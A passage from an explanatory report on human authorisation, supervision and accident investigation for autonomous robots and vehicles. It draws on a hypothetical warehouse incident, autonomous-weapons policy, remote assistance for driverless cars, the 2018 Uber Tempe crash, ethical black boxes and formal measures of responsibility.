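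By this test, the robot needed new approval at 05:40. Nair had authorised the start on the understanding that the racks had enough space, and this was no longer true.

But Nair's original order contained no limits or expiry conditions, so the company could argue that "have dock 4 clear by 06:00" authorised any method of clearing the dock. This is a weak argument for blaming Nair, who didn't know about the new plan. The order's lack of limits is a fairly good reason to blame the company, because it let robots start work on such orders.

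### Activation in weapons policy

The stakes are much higher when a robot carries a weapon, because activating it may be the last human decision before it kills someone. The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023) defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator.

The directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A commander may do this by choosing where, when and against what kind of target to activate the weapon. The directive doesn't require a person to approve each target, though people often think it does. Because it doesn't define "appropriate", it leaves room for defences against missile attacks, which may allow only seconds to respond, but it also gives commanders little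 help in judging how much control is enough.

Other, more specific parts require people who authorise, direct or operate these weapons to use appropriate care and follow the law of war, the weapon's safety rules and the rules of engagement. The weapon must complete its engagements within a time and area consistent with its commanders' and operators' intentions. If it can't, it must end the engagement or get more input from an operator. The warehouse equivalent would be a robot that stops or asks an operator when it can't finish by 06:00 within its permitted area.

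The directive also distinguishes between approving particular targets and approving a type of target. A semi-autonomous weapon may engage only individual targets or specific groups that an operator has selected. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific group, but "tanks of this model" doesn't. Similarly, a person who approves "any free floor" rather than bay C leaves the choice of place to the robot.

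Unless an exception applies, three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before the armed forces put it into use. The exceptions include some supervised systems that defend bases or ships against incoming weapons, and the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the review for urgent military need. A modified weapon needs a new review if changes to its algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected countermeasures mean the earlier approval no longer covers it. A warehouse operator could use most of these criteria to decide when a robot needs new tests.

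The current version, dated 25 January 2023, replaced one from 2012. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft defence bill that would write the requirement for appropriate human judgement into law, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*.

### The UN talks on autonomous weapons

Governments have discussed international rules for lethal autonomous weapons systems for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. A group of governmental experts drafted possible terms. Its *Rolling text* (2025) included limits on target types, duration, area and the number of engagements. It also included a measure to prevent a weapon from significantly changing its mission parameters without human intervention.

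This would be an international version of requiring new approval for a new plan, but states disagree about how far such a rule should go. In September 2026, as the experts were finishing their report, Turkey said it understood the text to allow autonomous functions within mission parameters that a human had authorised beforehand, according to a United Nations transcript. Turkey also rejected any need for constant, direct human control.

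The experts adopted their final report by consensus that month, affirming that compliance with international law requires human control and judgement. But Russia, the United States and others weakened the text, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), and the final version has no references to predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability. A commander who can't predict what a weapon will do will struggle to justify activating it.

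The conference that followed in November failed to authorise negotiations on a binding treaty. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the experts will instead draft an international instrument in 2027 and 2028, and that states will decide afterwards whether to make it binding.

Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the call for binding rules. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported or were open to negotiating such rules. Many governments argue that the existing laws of war were not written with machines that choose targets in mind. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* records Austria's statement at a preparatory meeting that differing national interpretations could undermine the law. The International Committee of the Red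 Cross (ICRC, 2026) also wants binding rules and regretted the outcome.

The United States preferred voluntary norms. Russia argued that existing law already covers these weapons, that they could reduce harm, and that each state should choose its own methods of human control. According to EU diplomats cited in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026), Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel also resisted binding rules. France suggested a document with both binding and non-binding parts, while Germany supported an "international instrument" rather than a binding protocol.

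Russia and Austria both endorse human control, so the main dispute is over who decides what it requires. If each state decides for itself, one may authorise a weapon for ten minutes over a single airfield and another for a week over a whole region, and both can claim that a human was in control. That seems a strong reason for common limits on time and area, though a treaty would not bind the main military powers if they refused to join it.

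### How often do people approve a bad plan?

All these forms of authorisation depend on people rejecting bad proposals. Walker-Munro and Assaad argue in *The Guilty (Silicon) Mind* (2022) that having a human in the loop is no safeguard against failure. In one of their hypothetical cases, sensor drones wrongly identify a convoy as a military target, and a pilot relies on that information in deciding to attack. An investigation later finds that the convoy contained refugees.

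People can also approve a bad proposal even when they have the right information. In a 1999 study by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, participants in a simulated flight task sometimes followed a computer's wrong recommendation even though their training and other, fully reliable instruments contradicted it. Researchers call this automation bias. How often it happens depends on the task, the display and the reliability of the machine, so the error rate from a flight simulator would be a poor estimate of Reyes's error rate.

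Some invented figures show why the rate matters. Suppose that the robots make 1,000 proposals a month, that 50 are unsafe, and that Reyes mistakenly approves 30 per cent of those. Reyes then prevents 35 unsafe actions a month and lets 15 go ahead. Now suppose that better software reduces the unsafe proposals to five, but Reyes sees them so rarely that he or she approves four of them. The warehouse is much safer, but Reyes's approval now prevents only one unsafe action a month, so it gives visiting drivers very little protection if the company relies on it as their main safeguard.

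Several changes could help Reyes find mistakes. As with the rover, the reviewer should have information that the planner didn't use, such as a live picture from a fixed camera above the dock. The request should show the pallet in its proposed position with the walkways marked, because it is too easy to just say yes to "Approve new location?" Reyes could also choose a place before seeing the robot's suggestion, though this would take longer. Helen Marsh, the site manager, can ask Reyes to explain a sample of approvals, since people in Skitka's later experiment missed fewer failures when they expected to justify their performance.

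Marsh can measure the error rate by slipping unsafe proposals in among the normal requests, with the robot set to ignore any approval of them. If Reyes wrongly approves six out of 20, the estimated error rate is 30 per cent. Even if Reyes catches all 20, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 14 per cent, because 20 is a small sample. Marsh should send some of these proposals while another robot needs help, as one did when Reyes received the alert about pallet 7.

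## Supervising robots at work and stepping in

Testing Tom Reyes's approvals covers only the moments when a robot stops and requests permission. The robots keep working for the rest of the shift, and Reyes is supposed to step in if something goes wrong. A person with a joystick knows what the robot is about to do because they control its movements, but Reyes has to find out, often while busy with another robot.

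### Four steps before time runs out

To prevent an accident, a supervisor must notice the problem, understand it, decide what to do and act. The times add up, so stepping in works only if

t(notice) + t(understand) + t(decide) + t(act) < t(available)

where t(available) is the time between the first sign of trouble and the harm. Suppose the robot sends its alert 60 seconds before it puts pallet 7 in the walkway. Reyes needs 30 seconds to leave the other robot safely and open the alert, 20 to find the right camera and recognise the walkway, 10 to decide, and three to stop the robot. That makes 63 seconds, so the pallet is already on the floor, although Reyes did nothing wrong.

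Any of these steps can also fail completely. Reyes may get no alert, or one too vague to show the danger. Even a supervisor who understands the danger may hesitate, because stopping the robot could leave it standing in the walkway with a raised load. And a supervisor who makes the right decision may be unable to carry it out with the few commands permitted, such as those in the EU's machinery rules.

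Cook and Smallman (2013) point out in *Human-Centered Command and Control of Future Autonomous Systems* that supervisors' attention and memory don't improve as robots become more capable. They interviewed 27 experts on unmanned military and commercial vehicles and concluded that existing displays already failed to meet operators' needs. Adding software to watch the robots gives the supervisor one more system to monitor.

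### How many robots can one person supervise?

The standard estimate is called fan-out:

Fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

Neglect time is how long a robot can work without attention before its performance falls below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long a person needs to bring performance back to that level.

*Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, by Olsen and Goodrich, derives the formula from the share of a person's time that one robot takes up. That share is interaction time divided by the sum of interaction time and neglect time. If each robot takes a tenth of Reyes's time, Reyes can handle ten.

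Suppose the warehouse robots have a neglect time of 20 minutes and an interaction time of two minutes. Fan-out is then 20 / 2 + 1 = 11, but Reyes has 12 robots. Each needs two minutes of attention in every 22, so together they need 24 minutes in every 22, which Reyes can't provide by working harder. Even with 11 robots, Reyes would have no time for a break or a phone call.

The company should be careful how it measures neglect time. Olsen and Goodrich note that simply slowing a robot down can lengthen its neglect time. They also suggest measuring a robot's performance by its progress towards the goal, but a robot could score well on that while blocking a walkway, so the acceptable level of performance has to include safety.

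The formula also describes ideal conditions, in which the operator deals with the robots one after another and there are no false alarms (Wijesoma, Acosta Calderon and colleagues, 2010, *On the Redefinition of Fan Out Metric for Human Robot Interactions*). In a real warehouse, two robots may need help in the same minute. The table shows the effect if the times vary randomly around the same averages of 20 and two minutes, and Reyes helps one robot at a time.

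| Robots | Chance that Reyes is already busy when a robot needs help | Average wait before Reyes starts helping |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 18% | 24 seconds |
| 6 | 44% | 1 minute 17 seconds |
| 11 | 79% | 4 minutes 17 seconds |
| 12 | 84% | 5 minutes 16 seconds |

With 11 robots, the supposed maximum, a robot waits more than four minutes on average. If Helen Marsh, the site manager, wants Reyes to respond within half a minute on average, the table supports giving Reyes three robots. Real waits are longer still, because alerts tend to come in clusters when a full set of racks or a failed wireless network affects several robots at once.

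If the robot carries on unless somebody stops it, nobody is supervising it in any useful sense during a five-minute wait.

The number of robots one person can handle, called fan-out, also depends on what that person believes about the robots. In *Fan-Out Revisited*, Perkins, Johnson and colleagues (2025) distinguish how long a robot can work alone from how long its supervisor thinks it can. In their study, the two most common fan-out models overestimated how many robots people could handle, and their own model predicts a bigger shortfall as the supervisor's estimate gets less accurate. A nervous supervisor wastes time checking robots that are fine, while an overconfident one returns too late. Training can help with both problems, but it can't raise fan-out above the limit set by the robots' ability.

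### What human operators added in a search-and-rescue test

*Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy* (Robinson, Williams and colleagues, 2022) examined how much a human operator adds when robots can already work alone. Its 16 missions were based on the Subterranean Challenge, a contest run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, in which robots search tunnels and caves for objects.

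The first four missions were hour-long runs in caves in Queensland, Australia. When the researchers analysed the runs afterwards, they found that the operators had steered the robots by hand for less than nine minutes in total. That suggested the robots might manage without operators, so the researchers set up a controlled comparison.

The experiment consisted of 12 half-hour missions at a test site in Brisbane, with three or four ground robots in each. The robots had to find 16 objects, including helmets, ropes, drills and a dummy representing a survivor. Two very experienced operators each ran three missions in which they could direct or steer the robots and three, on the same courses, in which they could not.

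The teams with an active operator found 90 of 96 objects (94 per cent), compared with 81 (84 per cent) for the robots alone. They also covered about 11 per cent more ground. However, most of the difference in objects found came from one pair of missions, in which the operator's team found 14 objects and the robots alone found seven. An added obstacle had narrowed a passage, and the robots alone failed to explore much of the area beyond it. The operator thought that steering one robot past a chair, or setting a couple of waypoints, would have solved the problem. In another pair of missions, both teams found all 16 objects.

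So the operators helped little on most runs but a lot on one. Nobody knew beforehand which run that would be, which is a fairly good argument for keeping a person available.

When the operators could intervene, they steered for only about two minutes per mission. They mostly gave the robots priorities, such as an area to search first. They stepped in to save time, to get robots through narrow gaps and dead ends, and to keep them off difficult ground. One operator admitted to intervening more because of a bad mood. But an operator recalled an earlier cave run in which taking over had caused robots to roll over and break.

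Directing robots also took attention away from other work. When a robot detected an object, operators who could intervene took an average of 1 minute 43 seconds to look at the picture, compared with 1 minute 8 seconds for those who could only watch. One operator could find out that a robot's motor had failed only by eventually checking on that robot and seeing that it hadn't moved, and wanted better alerts.

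The study doesn't show that robots can do without supervision. Even in the "full autonomy" missions, the operator had to confirm each find, because the detection software produced many false alarms. A safety observer with an emergency stop also followed every robot. The "full autonomy" missions had three emergency stops and the others had two, too few to show which arrangement was safer. Each operator had done about 100 runs, so a new supervisor would probably do worse. Robinson and colleagues also cite earlier research suggesting that people can manage four to eight semi-autonomous robots, well below Reyes's 12.

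### Remote assistance for driverless cars in 2026

Driverless taxi companies have far more vehicles per person. In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 remote assistance agents on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026). That is about 43 cars per agent, although some cars are parked at any moment. The fleet was driving more than four million miles a week, or about 340 miles for each hour an agent was on duty.

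This ratio is possible because the agents don't watch the cars. A car that meets something confusing, such as an unusual road closure, sends a request to whichever qualified agent is free. The agent gives advice, which the driving software may use or reject, and is then available for other requests. Waymo says its service doesn't rely on remote drivers.

If each request took an agent 30 seconds, one agent could handle 43 cars (a fan-out of 43) only if each car could drive for 21 minutes without help (its neglect time). Waymo might achieve that easily, but outsiders can't check, because the company doesn't publish how often its cars request help.

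In February 2026, Senator Edward Markey of Massachusetts asked Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox for this number. All seven refused to disclose it, according to his office's *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026).

The companies gave various reasons for not disclosing how often their vehicles request assistance. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, wrote only that the frequency varies and that Aurora is confident in its procedures. May Mobility argued that companies measure assistance differently, so comparisons could mislead. Waymo called the figures trade secrets and added that its software resolves most requests before an agent answers. These are reasonable objections to ranking companies by a raw number, but weaker reasons for withholding it from a regulator, who needs to know whether 70 agents are enough on a night with unusually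 many requests.

Markey's office also found that average one-way latency, the time a signal takes to travel between car and agent, ranged from about 100 to 300 milliseconds. Waymo reported 150 milliseconds for its US centres and 250 for those in the Philippines, while Aurora and Tesla gave no figures. Markey's office cites research suggesting that 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but no standard sets a safe delay for remote advice.

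The companies replied that latency matters less when the car keeps driving itself. They are probably right about ordinary requests. Waymo says an answer takes "a matter of seconds", including the agent's thinking time, so an extra tenth of a second makes little difference. But a faster network won't solve the problem if a car needs advice before the agent can answer.

Waymo was the only company with overseas agents, who made up about half its workforce. They need a Philippine driving licence but don't need an American one. Markey's office considers this a safety risk because road rules differ. Waymo answers that it trains these agents on local rules and keeps its most complex work, such as responding to collisions, in the United States. Training could well teach the rules better than an old driving test did, but Waymo would have to publish error rates for its overseas and US-based agents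 to settle the matter.

Every company told Markey that its software would ignore dangerous advice. Markey's office doubts this because of an incident that the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated. A Waymo car relied on incorrect information from a remote agent and illegally passed a school bus that had its stop sign extended. The incident shows that someone who only gives advice can still contribute to a dangerous manoeuvre, but not how often this happens.

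Agents who give "advice" also have different powers at different companies. Tesla says in its reply that its operators can, as a last resort, drive a car remotely at up to 10 miles per hour. Waymo has a tool for moving a stopped car off a fast road at 2 miles per hour, which it says it has used only in training. An investigator therefore needs to know what the agent could do as well as the agent's job title.

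Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* reports that Markey asked the US road safety regulator to investigate the industry and said new legislation was on the way.

The replies contain some good ideas for a warehouse. Zoox says it tracks how busy its agents are and, if necessary, adds staff or takes robotaxis out of service. Marsh could similarly pause the least urgent robots whenever two alerts are waiting. May Mobility requires a ten-minute break for every 75 minutes of work. Aurora's shifts last 12 hours with breaks, which seems long for a job that depends on attention.

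### The Tempe crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car, a Volvo fitted with the company's experimental self-driving software, killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez, a safety driver employed by Uber, sat behind the wheel. Her job was to watch the road and the system, keep her hands near the steering wheel and a foot near the brake, and take over in an emergency.

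The car had been driving itself for about 19 minutes and was on its second lap of a test route. This is the sequence in the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019):

| Seconds before impact | Car | Safety driver |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 | Travels at 44 mph | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Detects Herzberg and classifies her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
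| 5.2 to 2.7 | Changes the label several times between "vehicle" and "other" | Still looking down |
| 2.6 | Classifies her as a bicycle, outside the car's path | Still looking down |
| 1.5 | Classifies her as an unknown object partly in its lane and plans to steer round it | Still looking down |
| 1.2 | Predicts a collision and starts a one-second pause before any emergency braking, with no alert | Still looking down |
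| About 1 | Pause continues | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and begins to slow gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Returns control to the driver | Turns the steering wheel |
| 0 | Hits Herzberg at 39 mph | |

Vasquez braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

The software never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian. Each time it changed her label, it stopped using its record of her earlier movements, so it failed to predict that she would keep crossing. Uber had added the one-second pause because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. After the pause, the car would brake hard only if that could prevent the collision entirely. Otherwise it would slow gradually, even though harder braking might make the impact less severe. Uber had also set the Volvo's own emergency braking to switch off whenever the experimental system was driving.

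The design therefore relied on Vasquez to prevent the crash, but the only alert came a fifth of a second before impact, too late for a human to do much about it.

Vasquez would probably have had enough time to stop if she had been watching the road. The car was about 74 metres away 3.9 seconds before impact, travelling at 20 metres per second. If Vasquez had seen Herzberg then and taken two seconds to react, the car would have needed about 62 metres to stop, based on a police estimate that it could brake at about 9 metres per second squared. The NTSB also concluded that an attentive driver could probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe.

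Soon after the crash, Vasquez told NTSB investigators that she had been monitoring the self-driving system's interface and that neither of her phones had been in use. Phone records later showed that one had been streaming a television programme. The investigators concluded that the probable cause was her failure to monitor the road and the system because she was distracted by the phone.

The NTSB also found that Uber had contributed to the crash through poor risk assessment, weak oversight of its drivers and a lack of measures against automation complacency, the tendency to stop paying attention to a machine that usually works. Uber recorded its drivers on video but rarely checked whether they were following the rules. Fortune (2019) reports that the company had cut the number of people in each car from two to one less than five months before the crash, and that its self-driving unit had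 no separate safety division or formal safety plan. The NTSB also listed as factors Herzberg's crossing away from a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

After the crash, Uber put a second person back in each car, started monitoring drivers' attention in real time and kept the Volvo's emergency braking on. It told investigators that its new software would have identified Herzberg and started braking more than four seconds before the impact.

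The NTSB doesn't decide who is legally to blame, so prosecutors considered that separately. In March 2019, an Arizona county attorney found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. A grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide in 2020. In July 2023, she pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

The only person convicted was therefore the one in the car, although investigators had found serious failures by the company. Some researchers call a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", because the person absorbs blame for a system they had limited control over.

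### Takeover time and vigilance

Experiments on driving give some idea of how quickly people can take over. In 2019, Zhang, de Winter and colleagues combined 129 studies in which drivers had to take control from an automated car. Drivers took about 2.7 seconds on average, but averages for particular test conditions ranged from under one second to almost 20. Drivers took longer when holding a device or looking at something else. These times measure only how long people took to begin responding, and someone who grabs the wheel quickly may still steer badly.

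Reyes's task takes longer than that of the drivers in these experiments, who were already sitting in the right car. A remote supervisor must first find out which robot needs help and where it is. The operators in the search-and-rescue missions took more than a minute to look at a new picture, though they had not been told to hurry.

Staying alert is also a problem for operators. In the 1940s, the psychologist Norman Mackworth asked people to watch a pointer moving round a dial and report its occasional double jumps. After the first half hour, they missed noticeably more of these jumps. Supervising a reliable robot is similar because the events an operator needs to notice are rare but very important.

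Attention alarms help, but people adapt to them. In 2024 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research group funded by insurers, reported on 14 people who drove a Tesla with its Autopilot system for a month. They learned to respond to the car's attention reminders just enough to stop the warnings from escalating. Similarly, if a warehouse made Reyes press a button every five minutes, Reyes might learn to press it without paying any more attention to the work.

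### When a duty to monitor is realistic

A company can reasonably expect a supervisor to prevent harm if the supervisor gets a clear signal, has enough time to respond, isn't already fully occupied and has a working control. A supervisor who is asked to answer when a robot stops and requests a storage place meets these conditions, provided that the robot keeps waiting. Asking a supervisor to watch 12 robots and catch anything that goes wrong does not meet them, however carefully Marsh chooses the supervisor.

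Some duties are feasible only if the operator's workload changes. Reyes probably can't watch a camera above dock 4 all night, but could check it every ten minutes if Marsh scheduled time for this and reduced the number of robots. These checks might not stop a robot from putting a pallet in the walkway, but they would give Lena Fischer, the floor worker, a chance to move the pallet before someone trips.

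Breaking a job into smaller duties also gives a fairer view of the Tempe crash. Uber was responsible for knowing that it was unrealistic to expect one person to stay fully alert for hours in a car that rarely needed help, and for designing the job around that limit. Vasquez was responsible for not streaming television, which she could have avoided on any night.

The same distinction applies to Reyes. The number of robots was the problem if another robot's emergency kept Reyes from answering the alert about pallet 7. It is a much weaker excuse if Reyes was watching a film, though Marsh would still have to explain why nobody had noticed Reyes watching it.

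The timed test before the first shift measures only one response. Marsh could also send Reyes 20 practice alerts at unpredictable points during normal shifts and time how long Reyes takes to stop the robot after each one. If the average is 40 seconds but two responses take more than three minutes, a 60-second veto window is too short, because any accident will probably happen during a slow response.

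## Reconstructing an incident and measuring each person's share

If an accident happens during a slow response, an investigator has to work out which decisions led to it. When a person steers a robot with a joystick, the investigator can explain most of what the robot did from a recording of the joystick. At dock 4, software chose the walkway at 05:40, and nobody was watching. Unless some system stored the details of that choice, the investigator can only guess why pallet 7 ended up on the walkway.

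### What to record

The table lists eight kinds of record an investigator would need, with the recording duties that the EU's Machinery Regulation will impose on manufacturers.

| Record | What it would settle at dock 4 | Machinery Regulation |
|---|---|---|
| The goal as given, and the robot's interpretation of it | Whether Priya Nair set any limits | No specific duty |
| The authorisation | Who started the robot, when, and after which checks | No specific duty |
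| Each version of the plan | When the walkway entered the plan, and which options the planner rejected | One year, but only for some safety systems |
| Sensor data and the map | Whether the planner had data on the walkway and the full rack | Only as part of the same data |
| Alerts | What the robot sent to Tom Reyes, and when it arrived | No specific duty |
| The supervisor's screen | Whether Reyes could have recognised the danger | No specific duty |
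| Interventions | Whether anyone stopped or redirected the robot | Five years, but probably only for changes to the machine |
| Software versions | Which planner and which safety software were running | Five years, for safety software |

The five-year log covers versions of safety software uploaded after the sale, along with data about an "intervention". That word probably means a change to the machine's software or hardware, so it doesn't clearly cover a supervisor pressing stop. The one-year duty requires machines with "self-evolving" behaviour and varying levels of autonomy to record how their software-based safety systems reach safety-related decisions.

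The planner at dock 4 may fall outside both duties. The European Union defines a safety function as one that serves a protective measure against a risk. Braking for a pedestrian clearly fits, but choosing a place for a pallet probably doesn't, so the regulation may not require a record of that choice, which is the record that matters most here. Both logs exist only to show national authorities that the machine complies, and the regulation gives the injured driver no right to see them.

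The AI Act goes further by requiring high-risk systems to log events automatically. Providers and deployers must each keep the logs they control for at least six months. But machines will get only equivalent rules, as with human oversight, and these will cover the provider's logs but not the deployer's. A warehouse that stores the logs on its own server may therefore have no duty under these rules to keep them. Helen Marsh, the site manager, should keep them anyway and make sure the purchase contract gives the company access to the rest.

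Marsh should also record near misses, such as a pallet in a walkway that nobody trips over, because they can warn the company of a hazard before anyone is hurt. The Commission also has to consider known "close calls" when it decides which kinds of machine need stricter assessment before sale.

### The ethical black box

In *The case for an ethical black box*, Winfield and Jirotka (2017) proposed that robots carry the equivalent of an aircraft's flight data recorder. The recorder would continuously store sensor data and the robot's relevant internal states, so that investigators could find out how and why a robot caused an accident. They call it "ethical" because they think it would be wrong to use a robot without one.

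*An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) turns the idea into a draft standard for robots that interact with people. The recorder stores sensor readings, motor commands, the motors' actual positions, and the robot's decisions, ideally with the reasons for them. Data flow only from the robot to the recorder, so the recorder can't affect the robot's behaviour. Each entry has a date, a time and a checksum (a short code that helps reveal corrupted data). When the memory is full, new entries overwrite the oldest.

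Each entry also includes the time on the robot's own clock, in case it differs from the recorder's. If Reyes had 60 seconds to respond at dock 4 and needed 63, a ten-second difference between the clocks could reverse the conclusion that Reyes had too little time.

The draft standard requires the name and contact details of a responsible person, which would save an investigator some time. But it makes the decision field optional, so a recorder could meet the standard without storing any decisions. This makes sense for a standard meant to cover very different robots, but a deployer whose robots plan their own work should insist on the field.

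The recorder also needs enough memory. *Robot Accident Investigation* (Winfield, Winkle and colleagues, 2020) reports that aircraft recorders typically keep 17 to 25 hours of data and some car recorders as little as 30 seconds. Thirty seconds may be enough to reconstruct a collision, but not a fall over a pallet that a robot left in a walkway hours earlier.

If a robot's planner follows written rules, a record of its internal states could plausibly let an investigator discover exactly why it made a wrong decision, as *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) expects. This is too optimistic for a language model, because the reason it prints for a step may not be what produced the step. The investigator can get better evidence by giving the same planner the same inputs, adding a rule about walkways, and checking whether the plan changes. Because a model's output can vary from run to run, the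 investigator should repeat the test many times with and without the rule. This is possible only if somebody kept the inputs and the exact software.

*A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* (Winfield, Webb and colleagues, 2024) describes a warehouse accident that volunteers acted out in Bristol in February 2024 to test the black box. In the scenario, a worker called Paul, wearing a powered exoskeleton, gets into a scuffle with a colleague, who falls. Paul then goes back to lifting boxes without waiting for a new supervisor, and a box hits Paul in the face. Two investigators who hadn't seen any of this interviewed the volunteers and examined the data.

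The manager in the story thought that Paul had been too upset to control the exoskeleton properly. But every reading had dropped to zero at the time of the accident, and the investigators concluded that the exoskeleton had lost power, as the organisers had planned. They were much less certain about the scuffle. The data showed no arm movements suggesting a push, but a fault had prevented the recorder from capturing the muscle sensor readings.

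The investigators recommended a "heartbeat", a regular entry confirming that the robot is on and working, because a row of zeros could also mean a broken recorder. They found some of the data hard to interpret and wished they had looked at them before the interviews. They also warned that logs can be persuasive and misleading, since they record only part of what happened. Still, without the log, Paul might well have taken all the blame, though one staged accident can't show how well real investigations would go.

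The choice of investigator also matters. In aviation, safety investigators work separately from anyone assigning blame, and rules allow the information they gather to be used only to improve safety, so that witnesses can speak openly. Marsh shouldn't lead the investigation at dock 4, because Marsh decided how many robots Reyes had to supervise.

### Changing one decision at a time

Once the facts are clear, the investigator can test each decision by asking whether the accident would have happened without it. Lawyers call this the but-for test. Winfield and colleagues recommend why-because analysis, which is built on this test. Investigators using it draw a graph of causes that includes things that should have happened but didn't.

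In their fictional example, an elderly woman falls while reaching for a high cupboard, and her robot fails to call for help. The investigators find that the robot didn't cause the fall, and that it failed to call for help mainly because it had lost its connection to the home's central hub, which her alarm bracelet also relied on. An investigator at dock 4 should likewise ask separately why the robot put the pallet in the walkway and why nobody moved it before the driver arrived.

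For the first question, the table changes one decision at a time and leaves everything else as it was. It assumes the alert reached Reyes 60 seconds before the robot put the pallet down.

| Decision | What happened | Change | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Nair set no limits | Nair forbids floor storage outside bay C | The robot uses bay C or waits |
| Authorisation | Nair started the robot | Nair refuses to start it without limits on storage | The robot doesn't begin this job |
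| Planner's choice | The planner selected the walkway | The planner waits for rack 12 | The dock is late |
| Response to the alert | Reyes didn't answer in time | Reyes stops the robot within 60 seconds | The pallet stays on the forks |

Each change keeps the pallet out of the walkway, so the accident depended on every one of these decisions. It required an order without limits, a start, a bad choice of place and no timely stop, and removing any one of them would have prevented it. Nair could truthfully say "it wouldn't have happened if Reyes had answered", but that doesn't clear Nair.

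The planner can't be held responsible for its choice, so the investigator has to next examine the people behind it. Omar Said could have added a standing rule about walkways, and Daniel Cho's company could have tested the planner with full racks.

The result of the test depends heavily on which alternative replaces the actual decision. If Nair had only counted the free rack slots at 04:00, rack 12 would have been empty and the accident would have happened anyway. In *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022) therefore state the alternative to both the action and the result, as in "this action rather than that one caused this result rather than that one."

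Beckers and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that will hit a stationary car in eight seconds. Its driver, Bob, would have ten seconds to take over, which is too long, so the car steers into a safety fence and Bob gets hurt. He would have been hurt worse if the car had done nothing, but he says he could have swerved round the stationary car if warned. Beckers and colleagues count an event as harmful if it leaves someone worse off than under a chosen default, and they accept that people may disagree about the default.

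An investigator can sensibly compare what people at work did with what their duties required and their circumstances allowed. If Reyes needed 63 seconds even when working as fast as possible, Reyes could not have stopped the robot within 60 seconds, so the investigator should instead test Marsh's decision to give Reyes 12 robots. The earlier staffing example suggests that giving Reyes fewer would probably have prevented the accident.

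### Degrees of responsibility

The but-for test gives only yes or no, and it fails when there are more causes than necessary. If a candidate wins an election 11–0, no single vote made the difference, yet the votes clearly caused the victory. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, deal with this by giving each cause a degree of responsibility:

degree of responsibility = 1 / (k + 1)

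Here *k* is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before changing this one would change the outcome. In a 6–5 win, *k* is 0 for each winning vote, so each has a degree of 1. In the 11–0 win, five other people would have to switch sides before a single vote could change the result, so each vote has a degree of 1/6. Something that wasn't a cause has a degree of 0.

At dock 4, *k* is 0 for all four decisions in the table, so each has a degree of 1. The degrees add up to 4, so they aren't shares of a whole and shouldn't be confused with the percentages of fault that courts set.

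If the remote stop was also broken, preventing the incident would have required both a working stop and Reyes answering the alert, so neither failure passes the but-for test. Each would pass only after one other thing changed, so *k* is 1 and each failure has a degree of 1 / (1 + 1) = 1/2. If Reyes also needed a camera picture to recognise the danger and the camera had failed, each of the three failures would have a degree of 1/3.

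The broken stop gets a lower score because the camera was broken too. The score is a reasonable measure of how close repairing the stop alone would have come to preventing the accident, but it would be a bad way to divide blame, because a company could lower the score for each fault by having more faults.

Chockler and Halpern use a separate measure, the degree of blame, to account for what a person knew beforehand. It is the average degree of responsibility over all the situations the person considered possible, weighted by their probabilities:

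degree of blame = Σ Pr(s) × dr(s)

where Pr(s) is the probability of situation *s* and dr(s) is the degree of responsibility in it. Their example is a firing squad of ten in which only one rifle has a live bullet and nobody knows whose. The person who fired the bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others 0, but all ten have a degree of blame of 1/10.

Suppose Nair had no information about how the robot uses the floor and reasonably saw a 2 per cent chance that an order without limits would lead to a blocked walkway. Nair's degree of blame for the blocked walkway is then 0.02 × 1 + 0.98 × 0 = 0.02. If Cho's company had sent a warning that raised the chance to 30 per cent, the degree of blame would be 0.30. The formula doesn't determine whether the investigator should use the second figure if Nair received the warning but didn't read it. Chockler and Halpern point out that a court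 may consider what someone should have known, and lawyers would argue over whether Nair should have known what the warning said.

### The person's share of the uncertainty

Those measures look back at one accident. A company designing a supervisor's job needs to know how much the supervisor will usually contribute. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, measure this as the part of the uncertainty in the outcome that the machine doesn't account for. When a machine gives a warning and a person has the final say, their formula is

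Resp(Z) = H(X|Y) / H(X) = [H(X,Y) − H(Y)] / H(X)

The symbols have these meanings:

- *Z* is the action finally carried out, which here is the same as the person's choice.
- *X* is the person's choice, such as "stop" or "allow".
- *Y* is the machine's signal, such as red or green.
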